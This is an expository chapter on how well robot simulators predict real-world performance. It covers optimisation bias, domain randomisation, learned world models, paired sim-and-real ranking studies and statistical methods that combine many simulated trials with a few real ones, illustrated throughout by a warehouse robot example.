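Everything so far applies to a policy that the designers had chosen without the simulator's help. More often they use the simulator to choose or train the policy, and the limit on what they can lose is then twice as large. Let π* be the policy that is best in reality and π̂ the one that is best in the simulator. The loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

J_real(π*) − J_real(π̂) = [J_real(π*) − J_sim(π*)] + [J_sim(π*) − J_sim(π̂)] + [J_sim(π̂) − J_real(π̂)]

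The middle part cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest simulated score. The other two can each be as large as the limit for a single policy, because the simulator may score both the best policy too low and the designers' choice too high. With the earlier numbers, the loss could be as large as 99.5 out of 100.

In the warehouse, the rule that steers around people scored 80 deliveries an hour in the simulator and 70 in reality, while the two-metre rule scored 90 and 55. The three parts of the loss are −10, −10 and 35, which add up to 15 deliveries an hour. The simulator overestimated the first rule by 10 and the two-metre rule by 35, so it ranked the worse rule higher.

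Choosing by score also makes a simulator look optimistic on average, even if it is as likely to underrate a policy as to overrate it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *simulation optimisation bias*. They imagine that developers draw n simulators at random from a large family, whose members differ in quantities such as mass and friction, and pick the policy with the best average score in those n. Write Ĵ_n(π) for that average and J(π) for the policy's average over the whole family. The bias is

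b = E[max Ĵ_n(π)] − max J(π) ≥ 0

where E is the average over all the draws the developers might have made. It can't be negative. The policy that is truly best over the whole family gets its true score on average, and the highest score in any draw is at least as high as the score of that policy.

Suppose the warehouse designers try 100 policies that would all make exactly 55 deliveries an hour in reality. The simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the winning policy will score about 67.5. It is overrated by about 12.5 deliveries an hour, although the simulator has no overall bias. The winner would be overrated by about 7.7 with ten policies, and by about 24 with a million, which an automatic search can easily try.

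More simulated runs of the winner would not bring its score down, because every run repeats the model's error. The designers could find the error with a real trial, or with another simulator whose errors were independent of the first. (Statisticians have also worked out how a few real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones.)

The example is deliberately unfavorable to simulation, since the designers had nothing to gain by choosing among the policies. If the policies' real scores also varied with a standard deviation of 5, the winner would score about 17.7 above the average in the simulator, and on average half of that lead would be real. The designers may then be right to pick the winner, because it would be nearly 9 deliveries an hour better than average, even though the simulator would overstate its score by the same amount.

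Treating the errors as independent is also a simplification. If all 100 policies relied on the same false assumption about the workers, their errors would be similar, so choosing among them would add little bias beyond the error they shared. At the other extreme, training may produce a policy that depends on a single fault in the model, as happened with robots that exploited a simulator's faulty collisions.

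Training a policy in an imperfect model can make it worse without raising its simulated score much. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* reports a test on two standard tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, using a simulated environment to stand in for reality. Ten policies for each task received 500 further training steps in a fixed learned model. Their scores in the environment fell by an average of 22.4 on one task and 28.5 on the other, while their scores in the model fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. One cheetah policy's score fell from 328.8 to 150.0 in the environment but rose slightly in the model, from 371.6 to 372.9.

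### Training in many simulators at once

If a policy can exploit the errors of one simulator, an obvious remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means training the policy in many simulators with different errors. At the start of each training run, the program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and sensor noise, and the policy has to do well on average over all of them. The idea goes back to Jakobi's randomised simulators of the 1990s. It can also apply to what a robot sees. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an object detector that Tobin and colleagues trained in 2017 entirely on artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and that located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

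Muratore and colleagues used domain randomisation to reduce the simulation optimisation bias. Their method trains a candidate policy in one random set of simulators, then several rivals in other sets. It compares the candidate with each rival in the rival's own simulators, where the rival has the advantage. If the candidate does much worse there, it has probably adapted to its own set, so the method starts again with more simulators. Training stops when the candidate's average disadvantage is below a chosen threshold at a stated confidence level.

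They tried the resulting policies on two real machines without further training. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to the centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained in a single simulator had solved both tasks there, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 runs with the ball and in all ten with the pole. The policies trained with randomisation succeeded in most runs. This is good evidence that training with randomisation can produce a policy that works on a real machine even when the simulator has wrong values for friction, delay and similar properties.

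Testing across randomised simulators gives weaker evidence about mechanisms that the simulators lack. All the policies had more trouble with the pole, and Muratore and colleagues suspected an effect between the rail and a worn plastic gear on the cart, which their simulators left out. They state that their measure of confidence assumes the real system lies within the randomised family, which nobody can guarantee. Adding simulators shrinks the estimated bias towards zero for that family, even if every member has the same fault. The warehouse designers could vary their simulated workers' speed, height and routes widely without producing one who steps in front of the robot on purpose.

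They could add such workers if they thought of them, but a policy that must cope with every possible worker may be slower than one designed for the workers who are actually there. The mathematical guarantees also weaken as the family widens. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) reports that a known limit on the gap for policies trained evenly across N candidate simulators grows roughly with the cube of N. The paper studies a variant that first uses recorded data from the real system to decide which simulators are plausible, then draws mostly from those. This makes sense for friction, but it could make matters worse for the warehouse, because a month of film from before the robot arrived would favour simulated workers who ignore it.

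Even a family of simulators very close to reality may not be enough for a safety claim. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example with two actions, one of which earns more reward but carries a cost that must stay within a fixed budget. The simulators can be as close to reality as one likes, but the higher-reward action stays within the budget in all of them and slightly exceeds it in reality. Randomised training therefore always picks that action, however the designers weight the simulators, and the policy breaks the real limit. Averaging over the simulators cannot remove the error because they all err in the same direction. A safety margin would help if the designers knew how large to make it.

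### Learning in simulation what to try in reality

A simulator that is too inaccurate to produce a good policy may still be accurate enough to help developers find one. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) begins with the usual method of training a policy in simulation and then using it on the real robot. For a task of H steps, a version of the simulation lemma guarantees that this policy falls short of the best policy for the real robot by at most 2H²ε_sim. Here ε_sim is the largest share of probability that the simulator can assign to the wrong outcomes in one step, and the factor of two is the doubling described above. If developers need better performance than this bound guarantees, they have to learn from real trials, and the policy that does best in simulation may be a very bad guide to which trials to run.

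Wagenmaker and colleagues' simplest example works like a combination lock. At each step, a robot chooses between two actions, and the real and simulated worlds behave identically until near the end. The best policy is to pick the second action every time in the simulator but the first every time in the real world. The robot can discover this only if it has already picked the first action at every earlier step. In a task with 19 such choices, a robot picking at random would do that about once in 524,000 attempts, and one that mostly followed the simulator's policy would do it even more rarely. The researchers prove that in such cases the number of real attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task.

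But the simulator correctly models how to reach the decisive point. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore use it to train a set of *exploration policies*, designed to reach as many different kinds of situation as possible. The robot follows these in reality, adds some random actions, and learns the task from what happens. The method then tests the newly learned policy and the policy that performed best in the simulator on the real task, and keeps the better one. Under certain conditions, the number of real attempts needed now grows only as a power of the task's length, and the result can be as close to the best policy as the developers like. The simulator's error must be below a threshold, but that threshold does not become stricter when the developers want a better policy.

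The exponents in the proof are too large for practical use. The number of attempts includes the task's length raised to the sixteenth power, which is ten quadrillion for a ten-step task. The theorem does establish that a simulator can be useful even when its best policy is not, but how well the method works on a robot has to be tested by experiment.

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested it on a robot arm that had to push a puck from the centre of a surface to the edge. They trained 15 exploration policies, and a policy for the task itself, in a simulator with random friction and noisy observations. Despite the randomisation, the task policy failed on the real arm. It still failed in all six runs after further training there, settling into a poor way of pushing. The arm learned the task in all six runs that used the exploration policies to collect data. Six runs per method is few, but if both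 methods had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that all six successes would come from the exploration runs was 1 in 924. The exploration policies pushed the puck more often, which gave the arm more useful data to learn from.

Here the simulator only has to help the robot find informative trials, and the evidence that the final policy works comes from the real arm. The warehouse designers could likewise use their simulator to pick a varied set of rules for short trials on the floor. If that set had included a rule that steers around people, they might have found the better policy despite its lower simulated score.

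Such trials cause some loss, because most untried actions are worse than the current policy. Parikh and colleagues compare exploring at every site indefinitely with running an experiment in which a random sample of sites tries other actions for a fixed period. They prove that any method able to detect a change will incur some loss if nothing has changed and the untried action is worse, and that a budget can cap the loss from an experiment. In a simulated fleet of vending machines, experiments gave the best results in most cases when demand had shifted at many machines and stocking mistakes were expensive. When mistakes were cheap, no method beat the original policy by more than a few per cent. A company with one warehouse has no other sites to sample, so its designers would have to experiment on some shifts and not others, and the workers would carry what they learned from one shift to the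 next.

### Simulators trained for the policies they must judge

Many recent simulators are *world models*, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what happens next. To simulate a long run, the network has to base each new prediction on its earlier ones, so its mistakes accumulate. *WoVR* (2026) warns that a policy in training can exploit these mistakes, and the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls such exploitation the central risk of training in a learned environment.

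Developers usually train a world model to predict well on average over its data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong goal, because a policy in training does not visit average situations. A model could be right about 99 per cent of them and wrong about a single one to which the policy keeps returning. They propose to choose the simulator M̂ that makes the largest performance gap for any policy as small as possible:

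min over M̂ of max over π of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)|

Dann and colleagues set up a game between the simulator and an opponent that looks for the policy the simulator misjudges most. Searching through all policies directly would be too hard, so the opponent instead acts in the real environment and earns a reward at each step equal to the simulator's error at that step. They prove that if values change smoothly from one state to the next, no policy's performance gap can exceed the highest total reward the opponent can earn, multiplied by a constant. The opponent's path also shows where the simulator is least accurate. The program collects data there, retrains the simulator and repeats the process.

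In a small demonstration, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind blew it downwards. A model trained on random movements had little data from the gap and predicted the wind there badly. The opponent went to the gap, and after a few rounds the model had learned to predict the wind. On five harder control tasks, Dann and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on data that under-represented the difficult situations, such as a foot hitting the ground. Their models' errors in those situations were between 1.55 and 2.20 times smaller. On the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the model became more accurate in hard situations at the expense of some accuracy in easy ones.

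They also trained new policies entirely inside the finished models. On four tasks, the policies from their models came close to the best possible score in the target environment, while those from ordinary models failed on three. Better data may explain part of this difference, along with the new training goal, because the ordinary models learned from data collected by a reward-seeking policy. In all these experiments, the "real" environment was itself a simulator. That matters especially for this method because the opponent seeks out situations where the model's predictions are worst. On a warehouse floor, those might be situations where a person steps out in front of the robot, and the designers could hardly let the robot seek them out at full speed.

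Success in such a simulator would still not certify the policy. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that training has already fitted the policy to the model's errors, which are the errors a final check would have to find. A second simulator, built by other people from other data, could reveal errors that only the first one has. But if both teams had filmed their workers before the robot arrived, the two-metre rule would probably pass in both simulators.

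## Robots tested in both simulation and reality

Comparing two simulators won't reveal a mistake they share, so engineers have to run the policy on a real robot to find it. In a *paired test*, they run the same policy in the simulator and in reality, with the robot and objects starting in the same places, and compare the scores. Testing one policy this way gives one gap between simulated and real performance. To learn whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, researchers test several and plot each one's simulated score against its real score.

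### Two measures of agreement

Researchers usually summarise the graph with two numbers. *Pearson correlation*, written r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If policy i scores S_i in the simulator and R_i in reality, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all the policies, then

r = Σ(S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √[Σ(S_i − S̄)² × Σ(R_i − R̄)²]

An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and an r near 0 means the simulated scores have little or no linear relationship with the real ones.

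Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the other number, *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), because ordinary rank correlations ignore how far apart the policies are in reality. Swapping two policies that are one percentage point apart hardly matters, but swapping two that are forty points apart does. For each policy, MMRV takes all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and finds the largest real difference among them, which is zero if there are none. It then averages these differences over the N policies:

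MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| × V_ij

where V_ij is 1 if the simulator gets the order of policies i and j wrong and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking gives an MMRV of zero.

The three warehouse rules scored 90, 60 and 80 deliveries an hour in the simulator and 55, 35 and 70 on the floor. The correlation between the two sets of scores is fairly high, at 0.71, but the best rule in the simulator was not the best on the floor. The simulator reverses the order of the two-metre rule and the rule that steers around people, which differ by 15 deliveries an hour on the floor. It correctly places the five-metre rule last, so the MMRV is (15 + 15 + 0)/3, or 10 deliveries an hour.

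Neither r nor the MMRV measures how close simulated success rates are to real ones. Suppose four policies succeed in 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of real runs and in 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of simulated ones. The points lie on a rising straight line, so r is 1, and the simulated scores rank the policies correctly, so the MMRV is 0. But a company that set a pass mark of 75 per cent in the simulator would accept the policy that scores 80 there, even though it fails in 40 per cent of real runs.

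A single policy that always fails can also produce a high correlation. Suppose four policies succeed 50, 52, 54 and 56 per cent of the time in reality, and the simulator predicts 54, 50, 56 and 52. The correlation, r, is zero. Adding a fifth policy that fails every time in both settings raises r to 0.99, although the simulator is no better at choosing among the four usable policies. *Tacinf* (2026), which tested eight versions of a gripping policy, checked for this by recalculating r without the two that never succeeded, and still got 0.961.

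A correlation over a handful of policies can also change a lot if one point moves. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods per task, so it pooled the results into 16 method–task pairs. Pooling makes the correlation more stable, but a simulator could then score well just by getting the relative difficulty of the tasks right, for example by making drawers harder to open than cups are to lift.

### The robots that slid along walls

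In 2019, many researchers compared navigation policies only in simulation, and one simulator, Habitat, hosted a public competition. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether the winners would also win on a real robot. They trained nine policies in Habitat to drive a robot to a given point using camera images. They then arranged cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three different ways and scanned each arrangement to build a simulated replica. Each policy made 45 runs in the room and 45 in simulation, for a total of 810. The real runs took 40.5 hours. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal.

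With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their real success rates varied widely. On a score that also rewarded short routes, the correlation was 0.603, but the simulator ranked nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

Part of the cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit an obstacle slid along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas the real robot had bump sensors that made it stop. Sliding raised the score, so training favoured policies that drove into walls and slid round corners. Because the program measured each step as a straight line, it recorded their routes as passing through the wall.

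Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The simulator matched reality best with no sliding and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for route efficiency, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five.

The researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same real runs, so the improved figures are not a fresh test. Turning off the sliding is easy to justify, since real robots do not slide along walls, and that part of the improvement would probably hold in another room. Removing all random error is harder to justify, because real motors are not exact. Kadian and colleagues took the result as a sign that their model of the error was wrong. The room was also easy to navigate. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) objects that it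 had large boxes for obstacles, an even floor and no doorways.

### Policies that learned from real robots

Kadian and colleagues' policies were trained in the simulator, so they could learn to exploit its flaws. Most later paired tests concern robot arms whose policies learned from recordings of real robots. Many of these policies are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a marker in a cup, and produce the arm's movements. One model may attempt hundreds of tasks, so its developers would like to use a simulator at least to find out which version is better.

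Li and colleagues built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER to rank robot policies in the same order as real-world tests, without trying to copy every detail of the real scenes. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm moved like the real one. To match the appearance, they pasted a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

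Li and colleagues ran more than 1,500 paired trials on two types of robot and eight families of task. For six policies attempting three kinds of task on one of the robots, the correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.924, with an MMRV of 0.056. When they randomised the appearance of the scenes instead of matching it, the correlation fell to 0.778. Randomisation disrupted some policies more than others and so distorted the comparison, though it can make a policy more robust when used during training.

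Each correlation rests on only six points, so this evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests. More trials make each point more accurate but don't add points. Three of the six came from the same model at different stages of training, including the very start, when the model could be rejected without a simulator.

A better test of SIMPLER was a prediction about the colour of the robot's arm. In the simulator, one policy never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded 29.3 per cent of the time with one of the corrected versions, while another policy was hardly affected. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper, and the first policy's performance fell more than the second's, as predicted. They had not fitted the simulator to this result, so the prediction could have failed.

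### Scenes built from video

SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only for a fixed camera, but many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. PolaRiS, which Jain, Zhang and colleagues describe in *POLARIS*, turns a video of two to five minutes into a three-dimensional scene that the simulator can show from any angle. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

The main test used five policies and six scenes. Each policy made 20 real runs per scene, 600 in all, and 50 simulated ones. People scored the real runs for partial progress, such as reaching or lifting the object, and the simulator scored its own runs on the same scale. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.83 and was at least 0.81 in every scene. Nearly all the same policies had scored between 90 and 95 per cent on Libero, an older simulated benchmark, although their real performance ranged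 from poor to very good.

Jain and colleagues also compared PolaRiS with RoboArena, a large programme of real-world robot tests, and found a correlation of 0.98. RoboArena had no results for one of the five policies, so the correlation is based on only four. With so few points, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The simulated tasks covered only a small part of what RoboArena tests and left out soft objects.

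These tests are less strictly paired than Kadian and colleagues' were. The real robots ran the original policies, while the simulator ran copies given a little extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training, small visual differences such as missing shadows disrupted the policies, and the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank them. Too much of the training also lowered the correlation. A company that used PolaRiS would therefore be testing a slightly modified copy of the policy it planned to use.

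SimFoundry also builds scenes from a single video, but it is more automatic and doesn't use the extra training. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested five policies on four simpler tasks. They also trained three of these policies on 50 real demonstrations per task and tested them on three harder tasks. Each policy made 25 runs per task in each setting. The average correlation over the seven tasks was 0.911, and the average MMRV was 0.018.

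Three policies are very few for a correlation. Even if a simulator's scores were unrelated to reality, it would put three policies in the right order one time in six, and r would exceed 0.9 about one time in seven. Chance is unlikely to explain high correlations on all seven tasks. But the policy π0.5 was the best or joint best on every task, both in the simulator and in reality, so anyone who already knew it was the strongest model could have named a winner on each task without a simulator.

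### Simulators learned from video

The systems described so far use physics simulators to calculate how objects move. These simulators model rope, cloth and piles of small pieces poorly, so some researchers instead use a world model trained on recordings of a robot at work. The world model predicts the camera image that will follow each action, and the policy responds to that image.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, recorded about 600 short episodes for each real task, which took one person around six hours. They tested four types of policy, at several stages of training, on pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping up small pieces. Simulated and real scores rose together on all four tasks. Simulated scores tended to be slightly too high on every task except block-pushing.

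The design favoured the simulator in two ways. Each policy started from 20 arrangements of the objects, which the researchers drew from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. The result covers situations that were common in that data, and a policy that reached unfamiliar ones might get a much less accurate score. Most runs were also short, at 200 steps or about 20 seconds, which limited how far the model's errors could accumulate.

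*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) describes a newer model that predicts a three-dimensional scene and the signals from touch sensors on the robot's fingertips. The model learned each task from about two hours of recordings. Four types of policy each made 20 runs in the model and 20 in reality on assembling parts, folding cloth and pushing the block. Their scores in the model again correlated strongly with their scores in reality.

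Learned simulators do worse on more varied scenes. Jain and colleagues ran their policies in Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, which often produced impossible images when the robot touched an object. People found the runs hard to score, and the resulting ranking of the policies was clearly wrong, with an MMRV of 0.23.

### When the rankings survive

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compared three existing simulators. Usually, a simulator's own developers choose the scenes, policies and settings for its test. The study matched nine tabletop tasks across the simulators and a real robot, and ran five vision-language-action models on them for 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. It also varied the tasks by changing the lighting or image quality, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object itself.

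| Simulator | Mean correlation | Mean MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER (no changes of object) | 0.402 | 0.128 |

Results differed widely between the four kinds of change, which the averages don't show. When the wording changed, VLA-Arena ranked all five policies in the same order as the real-world tests. When the lighting or image quality changed, its ranking had zero correlation with the real one. A simulator's good result under one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that it will do well under another.

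The study also compared the causes of the policies' failures in simulation and in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts, new wording and visual changes. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance by far the most and unfamiliar objects much less, so a team that relied on it might spend months on the wrong weakness. The two simulators with the better rankings also reproduced the pattern of failures more closely, but three simulators are too few to establish a general rule.

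Extra training in REALM on ten demonstrations per task raised its average correlation with the real results from 0.785 to 0.878 and brought the pattern of failures closer to the real one. With twenty demonstrations, the pattern matched the real one less well than it had without extra training. The researchers suggest that the policies had learned the simulated tasks so well that changes such as new wording no longer hurt their performance. The researchers chose ten demonstrations by comparing the simulated results with the real runs, so a team without real runs would not have known when to stop training.

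The study ran each policy on a real robot only five times per task under each kind of change, or about 45 times over the nine tasks. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured rate over 45 runs will typically be off by about seven percentage points, so some of the ranking from the real runs may be due to chance. The policy that did best in simulation also did best in reality in 8 of 11 comparisons, but always choosing π0.5 would have been right just as often. The researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators, since they used one type of robot and only tabletop tasks.

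SIMPLER scored 0.924 in its developers' test but 0.402 here, and other simulators have also done worse outside their developers' tests. When Ranawaka and colleagues rebuilt their own scenes in PolaRiS and left out its extra training, its average correlation was about 0.31, and on two tasks it was negative. Wang and colleagues found that their video simulator predicted images more accurately than a rival, Cosmos, but *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics* found the reverse.

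None of these retests was quite fair. The policies or tasks differed, PolaRiS depends on the step that its rivals omitted, and the later video comparison gave the models about a third as many recordings per task. Developers also have little reason to spend weeks tuning a competitor's system. But a company that adopts a simulator for its own warehouse is in much the same position as these outsiders, so its results are more likely to resemble theirs than the developers' best figure, unless it does the same tuning and runs its own paired test.

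### What the scores support

Level claims have the weakest support of the claims that these tests check directly. The table gives π0.5's success rates in SimFoundry, which had the highest average correlation of the scenes built from video.

| Task | Real success (%) | Simulated success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a cup | 92 | 88 |
| Put a cup in a bowl | 100 | 92 |
| Put two fruits on a plate | 72 | 80 |
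| Clear a table into a box | 40 | 36 |
| Stack a bowl and a cup on a plate | 100 | 64 |
| Store a marker in a drawer | 60 | 20 |
| Throw a cup into a lidded bin | 48 | 4 |

Across all the policies, the simulated and real success rates differed by an average of about 9 percentage points on the first four tasks and 36 on the last three, where the simulated rates were almost always too low. Much of the error on the marker task came from the drawer. When Ranawaka and colleagues started the simulated runs with the drawer already open, π0.5 succeeded 76 per cent of the time instead of 20. A company with a pass mark of 50 per cent would have wrongly rejected π0.5 for the task based on the 20 per cent result.

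The opposite error occurred with a policy trained inside SimFoundry to throw a cup into a bin with a two-armed robot. It succeeded in 97 per cent of simulated runs but never in reality. Training with three extra versions of the objects raised its real success rate to 45 per cent, but its simulated score, already near the maximum, rose only to 98. Another SimFoundry policy, which put a pot on a stove, succeeded in 85 per cent of simulated runs and 91 per cent of real ones, so no single correction would fix both scores. A developer who needs the real success rate has to measure it in real runs, although some methods combine a few of these with many simulated runs to narrow the confidence interval.

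The evidence that simulators can rank policies correctly is much better. Several teams, using different simulators and robots, have found that policies which do much better in a carefully matched simulator usually do better in reality. This is most reliable when the policies learned from real data, the tasks are short and similar to those tested, and the gap between the policies is large. A team can use such a simulator to discard its worst versions before testing on a robot. The tests give far less reason to trust a simulator's ranking when two good policies differ by three points, or when the policies were trained to score well in that simulator.

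The warehouse designers could meet some of these conditions by running three or four varied rules on the floor for a few days and checking whether the simulator ranks them correctly. They would discover that the simulator ranks them incorrectly if they included the rule that steers the robot around people. If they tested only rules that stop the robot, at two, three and five metres, they might find a high correlation between simulated and real results and wrongly conclude that they could trust the simulator with any rule.

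These studies provide almost no support for safety claims. They typically include 20 to 25 real runs per task, and a policy that fails in 14 per cent of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 without a failure. Success rates also leave out most of what makes a failure serious. In Kadian and colleagues' test, a robot could hit the cardboard boxes up to 40 times and still be counted as successful. The robots in these tests worked around boxes, cups and rope, so the results don't show how people would behave once they learned that a robot always stops for them.

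## Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Fifty runs on a real robot give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If the true rate is 60 per cent, the rate over 50 runs will usually fall between 46 and 74 per cent. A simulator can easily produce enough runs to make this chance error negligible, but its mistakes affect every run. Statisticians combine real and simulated runs by using the real ones to measure the simulator's average error, then correcting the simulated success rate by that amount.

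### The corrected estimate

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the warehouse designers want to know how often their robot delivers a box within two minutes. They draw jobs at random from those the robot will face, each with its own shelf, packing table, hour of the day and number of workers nearby. The robot does 50 of these jobs both on the warehouse floor and in the simulator, and another 5,000 only in the simulator.

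In the 5,000 simulated jobs, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. In the 50 paired jobs, it succeeds 37 times in the simulator (74 per cent) and 32 times on the floor (64 per cent). The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by ten points, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 10, or 60 per cent.

The real runs alone would have given an estimate of 64 per cent. Simulation improves the estimate by revealing that the 50 jobs happened to be easy, because the simulated robot scored 74 per cent on them but only 70 per cent in general. Subtracting this 4-point difference gives 60 per cent, which matches the true rate exactly only by luck.

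Let R_i and S_i be the real and simulated scores in paired run i, and S′_j the score in the extra simulated run j. With n paired runs and N extra ones, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ_j S′_j + (1/n) Σ_i (R_i − S_i)

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. They introduced it in 2023 for problems such as sorting galaxies by shape, where people can label a few images reliably and a computer can label many more, but less reliably. The estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is, because the simulator's average error raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount.

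A bad simulator does make the estimate less precise. Its variance, which measures how much it would vary if the designers repeated the whole exercise with new jobs, is

Var(real − sim)/n + Var(sim)/N

With 5,000 extra simulated runs, the second term is close to zero. The first depends on how well the real and simulated outcomes of the same job agree. A yes-or-no outcome with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the real robot and 0.21 for the simulated one. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.7, the variance of their difference is about 0.136, and the estimate has a variance of 0.136/50 + 0.21/5,000, or 0.00276. Without the simulator, the designers would need about 87 real runs to get the same variance. With an infinite number of simulated runs, the estimate would match one from about 88 real runs.

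### How much weight to give the simulator

If the correlation is only 0.3, the variance of the difference rises to 0.315, and the 50 paired runs give only as much precision as 38 ordinary ones. Subtracting the simulated scores adds more noise than it removes, so the designers would do better to ignore the simulator. At these success rates, subtracting helps only when the correlation is above about 0.47.

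The remedy is to multiply every simulated score by a weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, use a weight of 0 to ignore the predictions and 1 to use them in full, and choose the best value from the data. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply a similar and older technique, *control variates*, to robots and cars. They show that with the best weight the variance is

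(Var(real)/n) × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)]

where ρ is the correlation between paired scores. The bracket is never greater than 1, so a simulator with the right weight cannot make the estimate worse. In the warehouse example, the 50 paired runs are worth the following numbers of ordinary real runs:

| Correlation | Simulator at full weight | Simulator at best weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 87 | 97 | 0.74 |
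| 0.3 | 38 | 55 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 27 | 50 | 0 |

By the same formula, even with unlimited simulated runs, a given precision still requires 1 − ρ² times as many real runs as it would without simulation. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the number of real runs by about half, and a 90% cut takes a correlation of about 0.95. Only a perfect correlation would make real runs unnecessary for the estimate, and the designers would still have to do real runs to establish that the correlation was perfect.

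### Savings on robots and cars

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the correction on a real robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to build a three-dimensional model of each from a single photograph. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it worked with other objects. They also tested a version of π0 that had learned to put seven kinds of object into a box. They gave partial credit in scoring the runs, such as half marks for a successful grasp.

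Each estimate used 60 paired tests, plus up to 700 simulated ones for the tomato policy and about 2,100 for π0. A single run from a given starting position can easily succeed or fail, so the researchers averaged the simulated score over 20 slightly different positions for each real one. This made the simulator's predictions steadier without adding real runs.

For the tomato policy, the correlation was about 0.7, and the method needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials than an estimate without simulation. For π0, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 per cent. When the researchers left out the hardest position, π0's average score was 98 per cent, the correlation fell to −0.05, and the simulator did not reduce the number of real trials needed. The real scores now varied so little that the differences between real and simulated scores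 had twice the variance of the real scores.

These savings are smaller than the variance formula suggests. For the tomato policy, the differences had about half the variance of the real scores, which should have saved nearly half the trials. The savings fell short largely because Badithela and colleagues' method gives a stronger guarantee. Its intervals contain the true average at least as often as stated, even in small samples, whereas the usual formulas rely on large ones. When the researchers used one simulator in place of reality, intervals based on control variates became less reliable as they added simulated runs.

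Even the stronger guarantee requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same population as the real ones. In the experiment, the researchers took the extra objects from online libraries and removed shapes with no real counterpart. In the four-position test, π0 averaged 82 per cent in simulation on models of the real objects but 77 per cent on the library objects. If the library objects were harder, the corrected estimate was about five points too low.

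Simulation can replace many more real trials when it follows reality closely. Luo and colleagues used 138 real driving episodes at intersections and 781 extra simulated ones to estimate how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles. Adding simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by 83 per cent, and matching that precision without it would have taken 807 real episodes. However, the simulator had rebuilt each paired episode from a recording of the same policy driving it, so close agreement was expected.

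They had much less success with a four-legged robot that had to walk at set speeds. Over 200 paired runs the correlation was 0.07, and the variance fell by less than 1 per cent. They then used 40 of the runs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. That reduced the variance by 6 per cent.

### Betting on the next trial

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng, 2026) describes a method that needs no paired runs. It uses a set of simulators, each of which supplies an average score and a variance. Before each real trial, an imaginary gambler bets on whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. The bet is larger when the simulators' combined prediction is far from that estimate, and smaller when they predict a wide spread of results. After the trial, simulators that predicted the result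 well get more weight in the combined prediction. The estimate is an average of the real scores, weighted by the size of the bets.

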